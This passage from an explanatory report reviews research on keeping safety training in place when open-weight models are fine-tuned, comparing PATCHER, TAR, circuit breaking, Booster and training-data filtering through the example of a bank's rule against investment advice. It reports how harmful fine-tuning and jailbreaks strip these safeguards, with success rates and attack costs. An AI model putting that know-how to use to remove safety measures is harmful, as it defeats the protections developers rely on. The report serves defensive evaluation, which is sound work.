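where L measures how improbable the model finds safe answers, and α sets the balance between the attacked and released weights. A mathematical analysis in the paper supports the shortcut. It bounds the error in the training signal and shows that part of the bound grows with the number of steps by which the real attack exceeds the simulated one. Reusing δ adds only a much smaller term. But the analysis assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one, which a defender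 can't enforce.

PATCHER's results for a model with 1.5 billion weights were promising but uneven. After one kind of harmful training, the model protected with PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18 to 27% of requests on three benchmarks, compared with 39 to 59% for the model given ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The reductions of 53 to 68% in the paper's abstract come from this case. After another kind of harmful training, PATCHER made less difference, lowering the rate on one benchmark from 76.1% to 71.4%. TAR did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in every comparison.

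### Defences installed with low-rank adapters

Two of the defences in these tests, circuit breaking and Booster, are most relevant to the bank's choice because developers can install them with low-rank adapters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit breaking as training adapters at several layers. The adapters make the model's activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original ones and keep its activations on ordinary text the same. Booster adds a penalty to safety training, based on how much a single simulated step of harmful training would improve the model's harmful answers. Hossain and colleagues used adapters of rank 8 to 64 when tuning Booster's settings.

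| Adapter defence | Tested by | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Tamirisa and colleagues | Jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time, against 72.5% with ordinary refusal training |
| Circuit breaking | Hossain and colleagues | Refusals at about 9–13%, against 10% without the defence |
| Circuit breaking | O'Brien and colleagues | Quickly stopped working, even when the new data had nothing to do with the restricted topic |
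| Booster, tuned | Hossain and colleagues | Harmfulness of at least 0.82 under the full-strength test |

Booster did better when Hossain and colleagues weakened the attack by shortening it and using very little harmful data. After tuning, Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, the reduction was only from 0.56 to 0.41. The bank might therefore get useful protection against a small amount of bad data in a customer's training set, but it would have to test this on its own model.

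These results don't show that adapters cause the weakness. None of the studies compared the same defence installed with an adapter and by training all the weights, and ordinary refusal training failed too. The defences also covered broad categories of harm rather than a narrow company rule. Still, the bank has no reason, on this evidence, to expect that merging an adapter will keep its advice rule in place against someone who wants to remove it.

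### Removing knowledge before the model learns it

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models by filtering documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then decided which of these to keep at a later stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and the stricter version removed 8 to 9% of the documents.

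The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

But a filtered model can still use information that someone puts in its prompt. Circuit breaking reduced this weakness, and the two methods together resisted more attacks than either did alone. No combination resisted attacks in which the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers had not trained them to follow instructions.

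Filtering training data works for knowledge that comes from a small set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it doesn't work for tendencies that require no precise facts, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and found that these were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data.

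The bank's advice rule targets the assistant's tendency to recommend products. To answer the legitimate twins in the bank's test, the assistant has to know what a bond fund is, what its fees are and how risky it is. It needs no further facts to add "so you should buy it". Filtering therefore can't remove the forbidden behaviour without removing the knowledge that makes the assistant useful.

### What a durability claim should state

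Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers learn what kind of attacker the safe is meant to resist, with no guarantee that it is unbreakable.

A claim about a model's durability should likewise describe the person who will train it. Protection against a customer's careless fine-tuning is useful even if it fails against a determined attacker, but the developer has to say which of the two it tested. TAR's developers claim resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps in the current version of their paper, but according to Qi and colleagues, they originally claimed up to 5,000. It also matters who did the testing. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but Casper and colleagues know of no training method that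 outside testers found to withstand more than several hundred.

The number of steps doesn't show how much effort an attack takes. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the full 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Good training data may cost far more. The weapons-related data and questions used in these studies cost their developers over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think training data could become the main obstacle for an attacker. Someone trying to remove the advice rule wouldn't face that obstacle, since anyone can write a few hundred investment recommendations.

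The claim also has to include the model's abilities at release, to show what legitimate users lose, and after the attack, to show whether the attacker got a model worth having. The *TamperTest* framework measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and compares models using a single score, the tamper resistance integral. The bank should publish the whole curve, not only the score, because a rule that fails suddenly after 400 steps and one that weakens slowly from the start could get similar scores. A customer who plans 300 steps of training would much prefer the first.

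For the advice rule, the bank might write:

We fine-tuned the released model 20 times on 3,000 ordinary customer conversations, for up to 500 steps, using standard software and a different random seed each time. We tested it every 50 steps. In the worst run, the model gave forbidden advice in 6% of applicable cases and refused 5% of legitimate requests. It always kept at least 90% of its original score on product questions. We make no claim about whether the rule would survive deliberate attempts to remove it.

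Even after twenty runs without a worse result, up to 14% of future runs could still produce one, and that limit holds only if the brokerage's data resemble the bank's. The brokerage should therefore run the paired test on its own version before customers use it. If the rule must hold against a brokerage that wants to remove it, the bank should keep the weights and offer the assistant through its own servers, where its checks still run.
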